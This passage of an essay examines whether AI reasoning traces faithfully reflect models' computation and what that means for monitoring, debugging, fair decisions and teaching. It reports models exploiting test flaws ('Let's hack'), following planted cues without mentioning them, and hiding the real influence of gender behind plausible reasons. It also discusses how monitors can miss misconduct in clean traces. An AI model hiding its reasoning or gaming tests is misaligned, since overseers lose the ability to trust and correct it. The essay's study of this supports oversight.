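Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the separate arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not record how R1 reached its answer. Yet the last column shows that people rated the one-sided argument the most helpful account of that process, and R1's own trace the least helpful. Readers can evidently find a false account of the process more satisfying than text the model produced while working toward its answer.

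In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. For the full trace, then, the figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points, including the apparent advantage of seeing both sides, could easily be due to chance. A better reason for caution is that people who found a trace helpful accepted more answers but judged fewer correctly (86.7% accepted, 55.8% judged correctly) than people who found it unhelpful (35.6% accepted, 66.7% judged correctly).

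### The two failures in four uses

| Use | Harm from omission | Harm from misrepresentation | Which matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for misconduct | A clean trace shows little | An innocent reason can cancel an alarm | Omission, unless the monitor believes the reasons it reads |
| Finding the cause of an error | The search has no end point | Each false lead costs a test | Omission, if someone tests the leads |
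| Justifying a decision about a person | The person can't contest the real ground | The person acts on the wrong ground | Either is enough to disqualify the trace |
| Learning a method | Little, if the argument has no gaps | Little, if the steps are valid | Neither |

### Watching for misconduct

Some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that a trace doesn't have to represent a model's whole reasoning to be worth monitoring, because it can reveal misconduct that might otherwise go unseen (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Models that exploited a flaw in a test or obeyed a planted instruction often wrote in their traces that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

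A model might write down something incriminating for two reasons. It may tend to think out loud, which training could weaken, or it may need to because the task is too hard to do otherwise. This need comes from how a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes information along. For each word, information moves up through the model's layers, and the only way to get a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones is to write it down and read it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

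Korbak and colleagues note that when a task requires written reasoning, some of that reasoning must appear in the trace, but the incriminating part may not. They also note that some harmful actions need little reasoning. When a task doesn't require writing, they accept that a clean trace is not strong evidence of safety. The arithmetic for a model that mentions a bad factor 25% of the time supports the same conclusion. Mentions are still useful in that example, because someone who reviews all 1,240 of them reads about five traces for each affected decision she finds, which is far less work than checking all 100,000.

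Dhoot and colleagues tested the argument about necessity on eleven models from six families, repeating an experiment that Emmons and colleagues had run on Gemini models in 2025. They chose graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer and added a cue to a wrong option. The cue was either simple, stating the option in a tag, or complex, giving a rule that the model had to work out first. They measured how often the model chose the cued option without acknowledging the cue, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no cue.

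With simple cues, the difference ranged from 0.03 for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The largest difference with complex cues was 0.17, for Qwen3.5-122B, which was tested with a different kind of complex cue from the other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often, but it almost always acknowledged them.

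They also tried five kinds of complex cue, including long multiplications and logic puzzles, at three levels of difficulty. Unmentioned use never exceeded 0.30 for any combination of model and cue type. This is encouraging, but the figure seems to be a share of all the questions, so a model could follow a cue on 30% of them, never mention it, and still not exceed 0.30. The result also applies only to the complex cues, since GPT-5.5 went above 0.30 with simple ones.

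The 0.30 also doesn't show that the models had to write out their working. Nobody had told them to hide anything, and those that could decode certain cues without writing still mostly wrote out the working. Dhoot and colleagues regard this openness as a choice, which could disappear under training that penalises it. They also can't tell whether a model that ignored a complex cue was unable to decode it or just less willing to follow the cue after spelling it out.

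Which tasks need writing also depends on the model. Being allowed to write raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the multiplications by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Anyone who relies on a trace because the task needs writing therefore has to test that need on each model they use, since newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can solve much longer problems without writing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their traces as a safeguard, but that safeguard has since weakened too.

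A monitor should treat a mention of misbehavior in a trace as a strong reason to look closer. A trace without one is weak evidence that the agent behaved well, unless the agent can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. The monitor should also give little weight to an innocent explanation that it can't check against the agent's actions.

### Finding the cause of an error

An engineer who reads a trace to find out why a system failed doesn't need every statement in it to be true, because she can test them. If the padded loan trace lists ten items and each test takes ten runs, she can find every strong cause on the list within 100 runs. With the trace that lists only income, she can confirm one real cause in ten runs, but she doesn't know where to look for the other three or how many runs it will take to find them.

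This reverses if she acts without testing. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". The engineers conclude that the system failed to detect the cyclist and try to fix its detection, which was working. They could spend months on this without correcting the misclassification.

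Even here, the missing information does much of the harm. If the car mistook the cyclist for a roadside sign, "no obstacles ahead" is arguably a correct report of its conclusion. A trace that also mentioned the sign would have given the engineers the information they needed to find the fault quickly.

For debugging, the most harmful failure is a false reason that leads an engineer to stop looking for the real cause. A denial, which Walden's paper ranks below silence, can have the same effect. The engineer can protect herself by continuing to investigate until changing the stated cause makes the error go away.

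### Justifying a decision about a person

Barez and colleagues found that researchers often rely on traces in the fields where decisions affect people most. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, the latest from June 2025, by how each used the traces. In 21.7%, the method or the safety argument depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher for medical papers, at 40% (14 of 35), and was 23% for law and finance (3 of 13). The law and finance sample is too small to show a difference from the average, and the survey covered research papers rather than systems in use.

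People usually want to contest a decision or do better next time, and omission and misrepresentation both make that harder. If the trace for a refused loan omits a branch manager's note that confuses the applicant with someone else, she can't correct the mistake. If the trace falsely gives her short time in her current job as the reason, she may stay in a job she dislikes for two more years and be refused again.

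An acceptable justification can defend a single decision even if it omits the model's actual reason, but it can't defend a pattern of decisions. If an applicant's income is too low for a loan, the refusal is defensible even if the model refused for another reason. GPT-3.5's reasons for choosing between two nurses would each have satisfied a hiring panel, even though gender influenced the choices. This kind of omission is worse for the group than for any one member, because every individual decision comes with an acceptable reason.

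Barez and colleagues answer the related objection that people misreport their reasons too by pointing out that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, whereas researchers often use traces without checking them. An organisation can check a model by rerunning the decision with the sensitive details changed. It shouldn't give the applicant the trace as the reason for the decision before doing this, and afterwards it can write the reason from the test results without needing the trace.

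### Learning a method

An unfaithful trace can still be very useful to a learner. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 misdescribes how the model got 95, but it teaches carrying correctly. A true account of the model's two parallel routes would be little help to a child learning to add. Barez and colleagues report a similar defence from medicine. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explain it with textbook knowledge, and the explanation would still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis.

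A student learning from a trace needs a valid argument with no gaps, and can check for both in the text or against a textbook. An error that the model corrects without saying so is harmful here because the student may copy the wrong step, whether or not the model used it. A missing step is harmful if the student can't fill it in.

The defence stops working when the doctor starts to trust the model because its explanations are good. Barez and colleagues warn that this can hide systematic errors. If the model copies from similar cases, it will fail on a patient who resembles the wrong ones, and nothing in its textbook explanation will show the mistake. Someone who wants to learn the method the model actually used has the same problem. A chemist who studied the traces in the molecule experiment would learn to reason from functional groups, which is sound chemistry, but she wouldn't learn how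 the model found the molecule.
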